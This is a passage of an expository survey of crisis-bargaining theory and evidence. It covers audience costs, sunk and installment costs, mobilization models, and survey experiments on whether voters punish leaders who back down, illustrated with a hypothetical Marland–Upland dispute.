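| Loss from war, each side | Chance that a leader is resolved, each side | Marland reaches lock-in | Upland's resolve is beyond doubt | Who may give way on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | Week 6 | Week 10 | Upland (20% chance) |
| 200 | 50% | Week 20 | Week 10 | Marland (25% chance) |
| 60 | 70% | Week 6 | Week 4.3 | Marland (15% chance) |

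Marland's fast-rising audience costs help it in the first case and hurt it in the other two, where war costs more or resolved leaders are more common. Under Özyurt's general rule, the side whose audience costs rise faster has the advantage only if the value of the prize divided by the loss from war is greater than the odds that a leader is resolved. In the second case the ratio is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5 and the odds are even, or 1, so Marland is at a disadvantage. If its audience costs rose by 20 points a week instead of 10, it would give way on the first day 37.5% of the time instead of 25%.

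The rule also shows when Fearon's conclusion holds. If one leader in ten is resolved, the odds are 1 to 9, so war would have to cost more than nine times the value of the prize before fast-rising costs became a handicap. Few conventional wars over valuable territory would meet that condition, but a nuclear war over a small island would. When resolved leaders are rare enough, Özyurt's game gives the same results as Fearon's.

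The two models disagree because they explain resolve differently. In Fearon's, a leader becomes immovable when her audience cost outgrows her loss from war, so the side with faster-rising costs always has more immovable leaders. Özyurt gives both sides the same share of immovable leaders, regardless of their audiences. That is reasonable if resolve comes from personal convictions, but less so for his own example of a leader who thinks that people at home would never accept a retreat, because such leaders are probably more common where domestic audiences are strong. If Marland had a higher share of immovable leaders, it would need less time to remove doubt about its resolve, which would reduce its handicap.

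### A large stake at the start

Özyurt concludes that a higher level of audience costs always gives a side an advantage, whereas a faster rise may not. Suppose that the loss from war is 200 points, half of all leaders are resolved, and both sides' costs rise by 10 points a week, but Marland's prime minister has opened with a vow that would cost her 20 points to break, even on the first day. Marland's resolve would be certain by week ten, but Upland's not until week twelve, so Upland is the side that may give way immediately.

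In this example, an unresolved prime minister has the upper hand but ends up, on average, 10 points worse off than if she had made no vow. Upland gives way on the first day only 8% of the time, and she incurs a cost for breaking her vow if she then retreats. Özyurt suggests that the opening stake could represent sunk costs such as mobilizing troops, but in his model only the side that backs down loses it, which makes it a way of tying hands.

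In a sequel, *Building Reputation in a War of Attrition Game* (2016), Özyurt let leaders choose how fast their costs would rise by taking a hawkish tone, with strong public threats, or a dovish one at the start. A hawkish tone is best when the prize is valuable relative to the loss from war, and a dovish tone is best otherwise. Even when a hawkish tone is best, a leader gains nothing from being more hawkish than she needs to be to overtake her rival. In the first case in the table, Marland's unresolved prime minister expects 20 points whether her costs rise by 10 a week or by 50. If neither side can go to war, a hawkish tone never helps, because it helps only by bringing lock-in closer.

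Özyurt thinks this could explain why leaders make strong public threats in some crises and avoid them in others. Britain made only mild threats to Iran during the Abadan crisis of 1951 but gave Argentina serious warnings over the Falkland Islands in 1982. The first President Bush threatened Iraq explicitly in 1990 but was vague about Bosnia. Özyurt did not estimate the value of the prize or the odds of resolve in any of these cases. They also fit the simpler explanation that leaders make strong public threats when they expect to carry them out.

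### Do the costs keep rising?

Fearon assumed that audience costs grow during a crisis but did not model the domestic politics behind the growth. Özyurt argues that a leader who holds a hard line gradually convinces people at home and abroad that she is resolved. This reputation helps her in elections and later disputes, so she has more to lose by retreating. In a longer draft of his 2012 article, Slantchev proposes that leaders make the public more belligerent as they campaign for support, so retreat looks increasingly like a betrayal of the national interest. He says he knows of no other explanation for why the costs would grow with the crisis.

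Audience costs must also be able to grow until the leader prefers war to backing down, and Slantchev doubts that they often do. If the prime minister's cost of backing down leveled off at 40 points, her threat to fight a war that would cost her 60 would remain a bluff however long the crisis lasted.

Fearon also assumed that one side's threats do not make it harder for the other side to back down. Slantchev points out a counterexample in Fearon's own evidence. In 1755, public British troop movements made retreat harder for both the French and the British. If Marland's speeches inflame the public in Upland too, the president's audience cost will rise faster, and the prime minister will lose some of the advantage that her own audience gives her.

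## What sunk costs signal in practice

Governments rarely spend money only to show that they can bear the loss, and when they do spend it, targets often fail to draw the conclusion that the theory expects. Sunk costs nevertheless seem easier to judge than audience costs, because judging a leader's audience costs requires understanding another country's politics. If Marland closes its port for a drill, Upland can count the idle days and estimate the bill without knowing anything about Marland's voters.

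### The search for a pure case

Textbooks usually illustrate sunk costs with mobilizations, military exercises and deployments abroad. These are pure sunk costs only if the spending changes nothing except what the target believes. Exercises come closest, and Slantchev suggests that maneuvers far from any likely war zone might qualify. But NATO's secretary general said the alliance's 2018 Trident Juncture exercise was meant both to send a clear message and to strengthen the allies' ability to operate together, which makes the alliance better at fighting.

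Alerts can also both sink costs and prepare forces to fight. Sawada and colleagues recount that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, warned that the Soviet Union would know at once if American forces lowered their alert. The alert kept the bombers ready to attack, but it was also using up large amounts of spare parts, which were a sunk cost, so McNamara wanted the bomber command to stand down soon.

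Altman and Quek (2024), in *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, collected the examples of sinking costs in the mainstream international relations literature and found almost no clear-cut cases. They think this is because a state can instead spend the money on improving its chances of winning or on paying some of the costs of a war in advance, which leaves it better prepared even if the target is unimpressed.

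Quek's division of costly signals into four kinds helps to take such mixed cases apart.

| | Cost is the same whatever the threatener does later | Cost depends on what the threatener does later |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk costs: building nuclear weapon storage at a foreign airbase | Reducible costs: preparing hospitals for casualties |
| Paid later | Installment costs: guarding and maintaining the weapons every year | Tied hands: a public vow |

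A foreign nuclear base combines a sunk cost with an installment cost. Adapting existing airbases abroad to hold American nuclear weapons cost $384 million in total, and Quek estimates that keeping the weapons at a single base costs about $260 million a year. The value of the yearly spending as a signal, unlike that of money already spent, depends on whether the target believes the United States will keep paying.

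During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. Prepared hospitals would not help the United States win a battle, but they would make a war less terrible for Americans, so the United States could recover part of the expense only by fighting. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received the report just before he decided to write his letter of October 26 proposing a peaceful settlement. He had also just learned that American forces had gone to a higher alert and that an invasion of Cuba might be near, so his decision can't be attributed to the hospital report alone.

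### Troops that change the odds

Fearon doubted that the expense of mobilization conveys much, because leaders in a crisis rarely seem to worry about it. Slantchev replied that Fearon had left out the fact that mobilized troops improve the odds of winning. Mobilization ties a leader's hands by making war more attractive, whereas a vow does so by making retreat worse.

Slantchev's 2005 model lets both sides mobilize. Suppose that Marland holds the mining valley and Upland claims it.

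1. Marland decides how much to spend on troops for the valley.
2. Upland sees the garrison. It either drops its claim or spends money on troops of its own and demands the valley.
3. Marland gives up the valley or stands firm.
4. If Marland stands firm, Upland attacks or backs down.

Neither side recovers what it spends, and each side's chance of winning a war is roughly its share of their combined spending. In Slantchev's numbers, multiplied by 100, the valley is worth 60 points to Marland, which would lose another 20 by fighting. The valley's value to Upland is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and only Upland knows it.

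If fighting would cost Upland 35, Marland spends only 7. Upland drops its claim if the valley is worth less than 33 to it. Otherwise it spends 33 on mobilizing and Marland gives way, so there is never a war. About 13% of the Uplands that mobilize are bluffing, because they value the valley at less than 42 and would back down if Marland stood firm. Marland still gives way because its small garrison would win a war less than one time in five, and the 13% chance of exposing a bluff only just makes up for the 87% chance of having to fight.

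Bluffing continues here because a resolved Upland would have to pay for every extra soldier it used to prove its resolve, and it already gets the valley for 33. A resolved leader, by contrast, loses nothing by making a vow.

If fighting would cost Upland only 1, Marland spends 25 and the outcome depends on how much Upland wants the valley.

| Value of the valley to Upland | What Upland spends | Outcome |
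|---|---|---|
| Below 36 | Nothing | Marland keeps the valley |
| 36 to 55 | About 5 to 12 | War |
| Above 55 | 50 | Marland gives up the valley |

The risk of war is 19%. A large mobilization by Upland ends the crisis peacefully, and a small one always leads to war. An Upland that values the valley at 50 could make Marland back down, but only by spending as much as the valley is worth to it. It prefers to spend 10 and fight, although it would win less than a third of the time.

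Marland would have avoided this war if it had known that Upland valued the valley at 50. It would have spent 37, and Upland would have dropped its claim. At the start, Marland would rather give up the valley than fight for it, because even its best possible war would leave it 2 points worse off. But after spending 37, it would be 37 points down if it gave up and only about 5 down if it fought, because its large garrison would probably win. The spending would therefore create resolve that Marland didn't have before. Because Marland doesn't know how much Upland values the valley, it spends 25, which is enough to make Marland fight but too little to make Upland give way.

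The two sides in this game cannot split the valley after they have mobilized, as real governments might, so the game probably exaggerates how often war follows when both sides have committed themselves this way. The argument that mobilization commits a government doesn't depend on that restriction or on voters. Slantchev concluded that theories in which democracies send clearer signals must explain why autocracies don't simply signal with their armies.

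### What people conclude from money spent

All these games assume that the target interprets the spending correctly. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) tested this in three experiments that randomly gave some threateners high resolve. These threateners were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but the targets were about equally likely to give way whether or not the threatener had paid.

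The payment was small, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, but given the payoffs, only resolved players should have made it, and targets who reasoned as the theory assumes would have treated it as proof of resolve. Many targets also gave way to threats that required no payment (51% in an online game and 56% in a laboratory game at MIT), so a costly signal could add less.

Quek's later study varied the size of all four kinds of cost. In December 2017 he asked 1,707 American adults about a country that threatens war over territory. Each read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10, and rated the threat from 0 (very unlikely to be carried out) to 6 (very likely).

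| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable only when the threatener could recover it by carrying out the threat. For the other three kinds of cost, the credibility score was slightly lower at a cost of 2 than at 0, though the differences could be due to chance. Quek takes this as support for Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal reveals the limits of the sender's resolve. A high sunk cost raised credibility by 0.85 points. A high installment cost raised it by only 0.35, which could also be due to chance.

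All four threats in the first column cost nothing, so they should have scored about the same, yet their averages run from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording of the questions evidently affected the answers, and part of the steep rise for reducible costs comes from its low starting point. Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows, but even they rely on members of the public judging an imaginary dispute, with no territory to lose if they misjudged it.

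### Nuclear bases, garrisons and shows of force

Nuclear weapons stationed abroad offer one of the better tests of sunk-cost signals outside the laboratory. Long-range missiles can reach the same targets from home, so moving bombs to an ally's territory does little to change the outcome of a nuclear war and is mostly a signal. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, compared this signal with a formal alliance, which costs little to sign but is awkward to abandon in public.

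*To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* summarizes, for general readers, a study of 23 publicly known foreign deployments of nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000. Hosting the weapons had no detectable effect on a country's risk of attack. Having a nuclear-armed ally reduced that risk and deterred attacks far better than an ordinary alliance. The summary concludes that in this case words are as good as deeds. But if nuclear powers tended to send weapons to the allies in most danger, the weapons could have helped without making the hosts look safer than other countries.

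Ordinary troops seem to deter an attack when there are enough of them to matter in a battle. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) notes that North Korea did not attack in 1949, when the United States had a substantial force in South Korea, but invaded in 1950, when only a small force remained. A small garrison also costs money and, by Schelling's reasoning about West Berlin, ties hands, but neither the expense nor the commitment deterred North Korea. The article also argues that a large enough British force in Belgium before July 1914 would have deterred Germany and prevented the First World War, though this cannot be tested.

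*Being There*, a study of American forces since the Second World War, finds that deterrence succeeds more often when a larger share of American military power is on an ally's own territory, and fails more often when a larger share is nearby but outside it. Nearby forces also cost money, so expense alone cannot explain the difference. Forces on the ally's territory can fight sooner and are harder to withdraw unnoticed. But the United States may also move forces toward allies it already expects to be attacked, which could explain some of the failures.

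Abigail Post, a political scientist, has studied threats meant to make a target do something, like Marland's threat over the dam. Her 2014 master's thesis, *Strength in Signals*, compared shows of force on land, at sea and in the air, and found the three equally effective. A higher sunk cost did not change the outcome, but targets complied more often when there was an element of tying hands.

She later changed her mind about the last point. In *Flying to Fail* (2019), she examined 210 threats and found that air signals made success less likely than land or naval signals did. She gives four reasons. Sending aircraft is less expensive and loses fewer lives, makes backing down less politically damaging, adds little risk of a clash, and barely shifts the military balance. Because aircraft have all four properties, the comparison can't show which of them matters.

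Post and Sechser, in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, tried to separate two of these reasons with new data on threats in international crises. They found that mobilization made threats more effective, probably because it changed the local military balance rather than because of any political effect of being seen to mobilize. Slantchev's argument includes this military effect, which the theory of pure sunk costs leaves out. However, governments choose when to mobilize, and they may do so mostly when they already expect to get their way.

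### Are cheap threats weaker?

If costs make threats believable, a country that can use force at little cost may have trouble being believed. In *Cheap Threats* (2016), the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain applies this argument to the United States. She argues that since late in the Cold War, volunteer soldiers, contractors, precision bombing, drones and borrowed money have lowered the cost of force so much that other countries can no longer tell from American threats how much the United States cares. By her count, American threats aimed at changing a target's behavior succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% afterward.

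In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a review of Chamberlain's book, Sechser doubts the count, which rests on 19 cases, 11 of them from the Cold War. He thinks Chamberlain scored three of those 11 too generously.

- In 1953 Dulles is supposed to have threatened China with nuclear weapons to end the Korean War. Sechser finds no evidence that the threat ever reached Chinese officials.
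- In 1970 Syrian tanks left Jordan after American ships moved into the Mediterranean. He attributes the retreat to mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance, and says that the ships were there to deter the Soviet Union.
- In 1972 North Vietnam signed a peace agreement after heavy American bombing. It had accepted nearly the same terms three months earlier, and the United States had to carry out its threat to get the signature.

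Without those three successes, the Cold War rate falls to 27%, almost the same as the later rate. Sechser admits that all three cases are ambiguous. With so few cases, reclassifying two or three of them is enough to make the effect appear or vanish.

His other objection is that if force is cheap for the United States, a target has good reason to expect the United States to use it. Chamberlain answers that targets such as Saddam Hussein expected some bombing but doubted that anything more would follow. Sechser thinks they were right. In 2011 President Obama said publicly that he would not send ground troops to Libya, so Muammar Qaddafi could see the limits of American resolve. On this view, a cheap threat can be credible and still fail, because the target would rather endure the bombing than give way.

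### A signaling rule fixed in advance

In the island game, a resolved threatener had to spend 0.32 to keep bluffers out. Sawada and colleagues show that the threatener can avoid most of this expense by committing to a public rule for when it will spend money, before it learns what the island is worth to it. The threatener remains free to fight or back down.

Suppose that the smallest visible action costs 0.1. The threatener announces that it will take this action if it turns out to be resolved and will do nothing otherwise. An unresolved threatener would gain 0.22 by taking the action anyway, but it has given up that choice. The target therefore learns as much from an action costing 0.1 as it used to learn from one costing 0.32. If the threatener is equally likely to be resolved or unresolved, its average payoff rises from 0.53 to 0.64, and the risk of war stays at 0.30.

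The meaning of the action now depends on the rule. The target would learn just as much if the threatener promised to spend 0.1 when it is unresolved and nothing when it is resolved. The better rule has the less common type spend.

| Chance that the threatener is resolved | Total spent in 100 crises with no rule | Resolved threateners spend 0.1 | Unresolved threateners spend 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
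| 20% | 6.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 50% | 16 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 28.8 | 9 | 1 |

When resolve is likely, then, a threatener shows resolve by not spending, because spending marks the threatener as unresolved. At a 90% chance of resolve, this reversed rule gives the threatener an average payoff of 1.23, compared with 0.95 with no rule. Tying hands with no ceiling on the penalty does slightly better, at 1.24. If the ceiling is too low to stop bluffing, the rule is better than tying hands whatever the odds of resolve.

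The rule is hard to keep, and the reversed version is harder. An unresolved threatener that obeys the reversed rule loses both 0.1 and the island. If it stayed quiet, the target would take it for a resolved one, and it could expect to gain 0.32. Breaking the reversed rule is therefore worth 0.42 to it, nearly twice as much as breaking the ordinary one.

Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could hold a government to its rule. They cite DEFCON, the American system that prescribes military measures for each level of alert, as a building block. But alert levels respond to outside dangers, which others can at least partly observe. Only the government knows how much it wants an island, so a court or parliament would struggle to tell whether it had obeyed the law. A parliament also seems unlikely to require a government to spend money on advertising that it won't fight.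 The model assumes that the threatener can't change its plan later, and Sawada and colleagues leave weaker commitments to future work.

### When the hesitant pay

Spending may indicate that a state is unresolved even without a rule. Sawada and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by the political scientist Noam Reich, *When Can States Signal with Sunk Costs?*, for a version of the ordinary result, in which resolved states spend just enough to prevent imitation. But Reich has also proposed a theory of crises, called dynamic screening, that predicts nearly the opposite. In this theory, resolved states don't bother with sunk costs or audience costs, and other states see a willingness to invest in diplomacy as a sign of hesitation.

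The two results differ because the spender has different alternatives. In the island game, an unresolved threatener gives up the island if deterrence fails, so it will spend less on deterrence than a resolved one, which would have to fight. Now suppose two governments would both fight if a crisis ended without a settlement, but one would lose 20 points by fighting and the other 120. If either could get the same settlement by losing 50 points to further talks and waiting, only the second would gain by doing so, and the first would rather fight.

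To interpret a rival's spending, a foreign ministry needs to know whether the rival would otherwise surrender or attack, which is often what the ministry is trying to find out.

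## Whether voters punish a leader who backs down

All the models above assume that a leader who backs down from a public threat suffers for it at home. This is hard to check against past crises, because leaders try to avoid giving voters a reason to punish them.

### The selection problem

Past elections are a poor guide to how harshly Marland's voters punish a prime minister who backs down from a threat, because a prime minister who expects to lose office for backing down will either carry out the threat or never make it. A historian who looks for prime ministers who threatened a neighbor, backed down and lost the next election will find few who backed down and even fewer who then lost, and may wrongly conclude that voters don't care.

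Leaders who expect heavy punishment for backing down avoid situations where voters could punish them. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz described the resulting bias, known as the selection problem, in 2001. In the island game, threateners broke some vows when the penalty was small and none when it was large, so a count of punished leaders would include only those who faced the lighter penalty.

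Leaders who back down in public are more likely than others to have a weak opposition or a good excuse. If they stay in office, that doesn't show that leaders who stood firm would have kept theirs after backing down.

Some researchers try to estimate statistically both the audience costs that leaders incurred and those they avoided. *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* does this by fitting a game to states' behavior, as Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco did. Some of its estimates are so large that a leader might prefer war to making concessions, but the estimates depend on the assumed game.

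### Taking the choice away from the leader

A survey experiment avoids the problem by using invented leaders. The researcher writes several versions of a short story, called a vignette, and randomly assigns each participant to read one. The leader's own calculations therefore can't distort the comparison between people who read about a retreat and people who don't.

The political scientist Michael Tomz published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2007, and most later studies copy its design. His American respondents read that a country had sent its army to invade a neighbor. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to use American forces to push the invader out, but sent none when the invasion continued. Because the United States stayed out in both versions, any difference in approval comes from the empty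 threat. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, its motive, its strength and the American interests at stake, so that the result would not depend on one kind of crisis.

*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) later repeated the comparison and found that the president lost 16 percentage points for making an empty threat. In further versions of Tomz's experiment, the president displayed force or used it in a limited way before backing down, and the penalty grew with the level of escalation. This partly supports Fearon's assumption that the penalty for retreat rises as a crisis goes on. It shows the penalty rising with each step a leader takes, but not simply with the passage of time. The reaction was also stronger among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on a government.

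### Why voters would mind

Backing down can keep a country out of a fight, so why voters would punish a leader for it needs explaining. Fearon thought they would because the country loses credibility, face or honor abroad when its leader retreats. Alexandra Guisinger and Alastair Smith argued in 2002 that a country needs a reputation for honesty when it negotiates, so voters have a reason to turn against a leader who damages that reputation.

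Smith had offered a different explanation in 1998, summarized by Chaudoin (2012), in which a broken commitment is a sign of incompetence. A capable prime minister of Marland would have worked out before her speech whether she could go through with closing the port. If she retreats, voters may conclude that she misjudged the situation and will misjudge others, even if no foreign government thinks less of Marland. Chaudoin also cites work by Scott Ashworth and Kristopher Ramsay, who treat the punishment as an incentive that voters set in advance to influence their leader's behavior. Voters may also dislike a leader who says one thing and does another, or dislike the threat itself.

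How much an excuse helps a leader who backs down should depend on why voters punish her. If they punish incompetence, she should escape punishment by showing that circumstances changed, because her original judgment may have been sound. If they want foreigners to believe the country's threats, even a good reason may not protect her, because foreign governments will still have seen the country back down.

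Tomz asked people why they disapproved of a leader backing down. Levy and colleagues report that 72% of those respondents based their disapproval on the president's inconsistency, or 61% after excluding those who thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation. Most were concerned about the country's reputation for resolve, and a minority cared about honesty for its own sake. In Levy and colleagues' own experiment, worry about whether other countries would believe future American threats and promises also explained much of the disapproval, while views of the president's competence explained less.

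William Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis argue in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) that the standard vignettes mix up audience costs with perceived incompetence. They describe a further test in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva. Some of their American respondents read the usual story about an American president, and others read the same story about the leader of a named foreign country. Americans have little reason to protect another country's reputation, yet they also disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down. The penalty was smaller for foreign leaders, but mainly because respondents thought less of foreign leaders who stayed out, not because they were more forgiving of a retreat.

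This is good evidence that national reputation can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't rule reputation out, because respondents rating a foreign president may imagine what that president's own citizens would want. People's stated reasons are also weak evidence, since someone who thinks a president is foolish can easily express that as concern for the country's reputation.

Voters also care about the policy itself. Chaudoin gives the example of a worker who will lose her job if her representative lowers a tariff. She may not mind a broken trade agreement if it keeps the tariff in place. Similarly, many of Marland's dockworkers might be relieved when the prime minister broke her vow, because they would lose wages if the port closed.

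### The cost of threatening and the cost of retreating

Tomz compared a president who threatens and retreats with one who never threatens, which combines the effect of making a threat with the effect of failing to carry it out. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the two by adding a president who makes the threat and then engages. The difference in approval between this president and one who stays out gives the belligerence cost, which is the punishment for threatening force in the first place. The difference between this president and one who backs down gives the inconsistency cost, which is the punishment for failing to follow through.

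On a seven-point approval scale, the president who backed down scored 1.36 points lower than the one who stayed out. Disapproval of belligerence accounted for 0.56 points of this gap and disapproval of inconsistency for 0.80. So about 40% of the apparent punishment for an empty threat was a reaction to the threat and the use of force.

Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues, in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, repeated the experiment in seven democracies in early 2023, with about 2,000 people in each country for each comparison. They changed the leader's title to suit the country and left out the leader's party. The table shows the change in approval on the same scale. The last two columns add up to the first, apart from rounding.

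| Sample | Backing down compared with staying out | Part due to belligerence | Part due to inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.42 |
| Brazil | −0.87 | −0.07 | −0.79 |
| Israel | −0.75 | −0.55 | −0.20 |
| Japan | −0.65 | +0.08 | −0.73 |
| United States | −0.64 | +0.38 | −1.02 |
| Nigeria | −0.52 | +1.44 | −1.96 |
| India | −0.29 | +0.53 | −0.82 |
| All seven countries | −0.66 | +0.19 | −0.85 |
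| Original American study | −1.36 | −0.56 | −0.80 |

Leaders in every country lost approval by backing down, but the overall effect was about half the size of the original one. The first study does not seem to have exaggerated how much people dislike an empty threat, because the inconsistency cost was almost the same in both studies, at 0.85 in the new one and 0.80 in the original. The whole difference comes from belligerence, which lowered approval in the original study. In the new one it slightly raised approval on average, though the average is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

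The overall effect is weakest in India because respondents there also approved of a leader who engaged, which offset much of the punishment for inconsistency. They punished inconsistency itself about as much as people elsewhere.

Views about force explain some of the variation between people. Kertzer and Brutger expected hawks to reward belligerence and doves to punish it, and data from Bassan-Nygate and colleagues support this. They scored hawkishness from 1 to 5, and their estimates imply that the most dovish respondents would take off 0.46 points for belligerence and 0.39 for inconsistency. The most hawkish would add 0.90 for belligerence and take off 1.35 for inconsistency. Both groups end up disapproving of a leader who backs down, but doves object about equally to the threat and the retreat, while hawks object only to the retreat.

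Hawkishness doesn't fully explain whether a public punishes belligerence. The Israeli sample was fairly hawkish and still punished it, perhaps because Israelis see little reason to join distant wars. Americans punished it in the original study but rewarded it in 2023, perhaps because American involvement in the Russia-Ukraine war had made engagement more popular. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues present both explanations as guesses.

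The split matters for the theory because only one part ties a leader's hands. The belligerence cost works like a sunk cost, because the leader incurs it whether she then fights or retreats. She incurs the inconsistency cost only if she retreats. Overall, an Israeli leader loses more for an empty threat than a Nigerian one. But the threat ties the Nigerian leader's hands far more tightly, because once it is made, retreating instead of engaging loses her another 1.96 points, compared with 0.20 for the Israeli leader.

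### Backing into a war

If voters dislike inconsistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Levy and colleagues call this reversal "backing in." Their example is Abraham Lincoln, who said in 1861 that he would not invade the Southern states but ordered an attack in Virginia a few months later.

In the summer of 2014, Levy and colleagues gave Tomz's invasion story to 2,226 Americans recruited online, who were younger and better educated than the population. Some read that the president had promised to stay out, and others read that the president had threatened to send troops. In each case the president then either sent troops or did not. The researchers avoided phrases such as "backed down" that might have prompted disapproval. Some respondents who read about a change of course also read that the president had received new information and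 that military experts agreed with the decision.

| The president's conduct | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and stayed out | 51% |
| Threatened force and used it | 53% |
| Threatened force and did not use it | 29% |
| Threatened force and did not use it, citing new information | 65% |
| Promised to stay out and used force | 41% |
| Promised to stay out and used force, citing new information | 51% |

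A president who broke a public commitment was 22 points less popular than one who kept it when the United States stayed out, and 12 points less popular when it fought. After a threat, a president who fought was 24 points more popular than one who didn't. After a promise to stay out, a president who fought was 10 points less popular. The public statement therefore changed which choice was more popular, as the theory of tying hands requires.

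Levy and colleagues could not firmly explain why respondents punished presidents less for backing in than for backing out. Respondents were somewhat more likely to assume, without being told so, that a president who backed in had learned something new. They may also have understood "we will stay out" to mean "for now," whereas with a threat to act if the attack continues, they would know exactly when the president must act.

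### What makes the penalty smaller

New information turned the 22-point loss from an empty threat into a 14-point gain. A president who threatened war and then backed down because of new information was more popular than one who carried out the threat. In an earlier experiment, by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in 2012, 39% approved of a president who backed down because of new information and 33% approved of one who had never made a threat, though that gap could be due to chance.

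Levy and colleagues later tested new intelligence and expert agreement separately, and each reduced the cost of inconsistency. This fits Smith's explanation, since a leader who learns something and changes course looks competent. It also makes it harder for a leader to tie her hands, because a target that expects her to find a good excuse has less reason to believe her threat. Real excuses probably work less well, though. The respondents were told as fact that the president had new information and that the experts agreed. Marland's voters would hear it from the prime minister herself, while the opposition told them that she had lost her nerve.

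The evidence on whether party loyalty also protects leaders is mixed. In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) ran an experiment between the 2016 American election and Donald Trump's inauguration. The leader in their story was Trump, Barack Obama or simply "the president." Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for an empty threat. Both Trump and Obama could reduce the punishment by saying that backing down was in America's interest, and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this justification from him.

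Voters may react differently to real decisions than to invented ones. In 2017, Trump ordered airstrikes on Syria after years of opposing them, and the political scientists Sarah Croco and Jared McDonald reported in the *Washington Post* that his supporters didn't care about the reversal. This was a case of backing in, which Levy and colleagues' respondents also punished more mildly. In 2021, Croco, McDonald and Michael Hanmer reexamined audience costs in more realistic settings than the usual vignette and found a smaller penalty.

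A leader can also avoid the penalty by appearing to carry out the threat. Shandler (2026), in *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs*, asked people to judge a president who had threatened force and then used either cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Respondents accepted even brief and inconsequential cyberattacks as forceful enough to meet the threat. If Marland's prime minister could satisfy her voters by disabling Upland's customs website for an afternoon, her vow to close the port would commit her to very little, and would be less likely to lead her into a ruinous closure.

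### From an approval rating to a leader's fate

These experiments show fairly consistently that people in democracies think less of a leader who threatens and then retreats, and researchers have used the same method in China and Russia. The experiments are weaker evidence that leaders fear losing their jobs, because approval scores measure the mildest form of audience cost. The costs Levy and colleagues list range from lower popularity and greater opposition to a leader's policies, through removal from office, to imprisonment or execution.

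Participants in such an experiment have just read about the threat and the retreat, but real voters may not notice either. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs depend on how leaders reach the public, which the vignettes leave out. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* similarly estimates that the size of these costs depends partly on whether the press is free and on the rules for appointing or removing the executive.

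Respondents also give their opinion immediately and about a single event. By the next election, Marland's voters may care more about grain prices than about a vow from two years earlier, so a 22-point drop in approval of how a president handled one crisis could mean a much smaller loss of votes. But nobody in the vignettes tries to exploit the retreat, whereas a real opposition party would keep bringing up the broken vow. And if politically active people react most strongly, as Tomz found, the leader may face more trouble from her own party and donors than an average score suggests.

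The vignettes also favor leaders who fight, because Levy and colleagues left out how the fighting went. The president who kept the threat had 53% approval for a war with no reported deaths or defeat. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that a threat loses much of its credibility if war would hurt a leader more politically than backing down. They compared backing down with every other option in a crisis, including war, and found that audience costs can be made very large relative to the approval a president loses by fighting. This supports the idea that voters can tie a leader's hands, but a president making the same comparison before a real war has to guess how long it will last and how many people will die.

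Even if a leader is certain that her voters would punish her for backing down, her threat is no more credible unless the other side knows it too. Most of these experiments survey the public in the threatening country, but *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) examines how people in the target country see the threat.

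## How the target reads a public threat, and how it can make retreat cheaper

A leader's vow deters only if the target knows the penalty the leader would suffer for breaking it. Suppose that in the island game threateners would suffer a penalty of 0.53 for breaking a vow, but the target believes there is no penalty. The target then learns nothing from a vow, so the risk of war stays at 0.44, the same as when nobody can signal, instead of falling to 0.30.

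The same ignorance does more harm when the penalty for backing down is large enough to lock the leader in. If Upland's ministers think Marland's voters will overlook a broken vow, they will finish the dam and wait for the prime minister to retreat. She will then close the port, even if she is unresolved.

The opposite mistake helps the threatener. If her voters would forgive her for backing down but Upland thinks they wouldn't, she can bluff without risking punishment from them. Upland decides whether to test her based on its own view of her voters, even though she would decide whether to retreat based on hers.

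### What Americans expect a foreign leader to suffer

Takei and colleagues reversed Tomz's experiment by surveying citizens of the target country. In October 2025 they recruited 1,404 Americans online, a sample representative by gender and age. Respondents read that in 2035 the United States and "Country A" were in dispute over an American military base in a country that was Country A's neighbor and rival. The researchers based the scenario on Iranian threats against American bases in the Middle East.

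In one version, Country A's leader made no threat. In the other, he threatened to remove the base by force unless the United States withdrew. Respondents then estimated how likely Country A was to attack if the base stayed. After that, they learned that the United States had kept its base and Country A had done nothing. They then said whether they thought Country A's people approved of how their leader had handled the matter.

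The share of respondents who expected the leader's people to approve was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. The leader was a dictator for about half of the respondents and the head of an elected government for the rest, but the type of government made no detectable difference.

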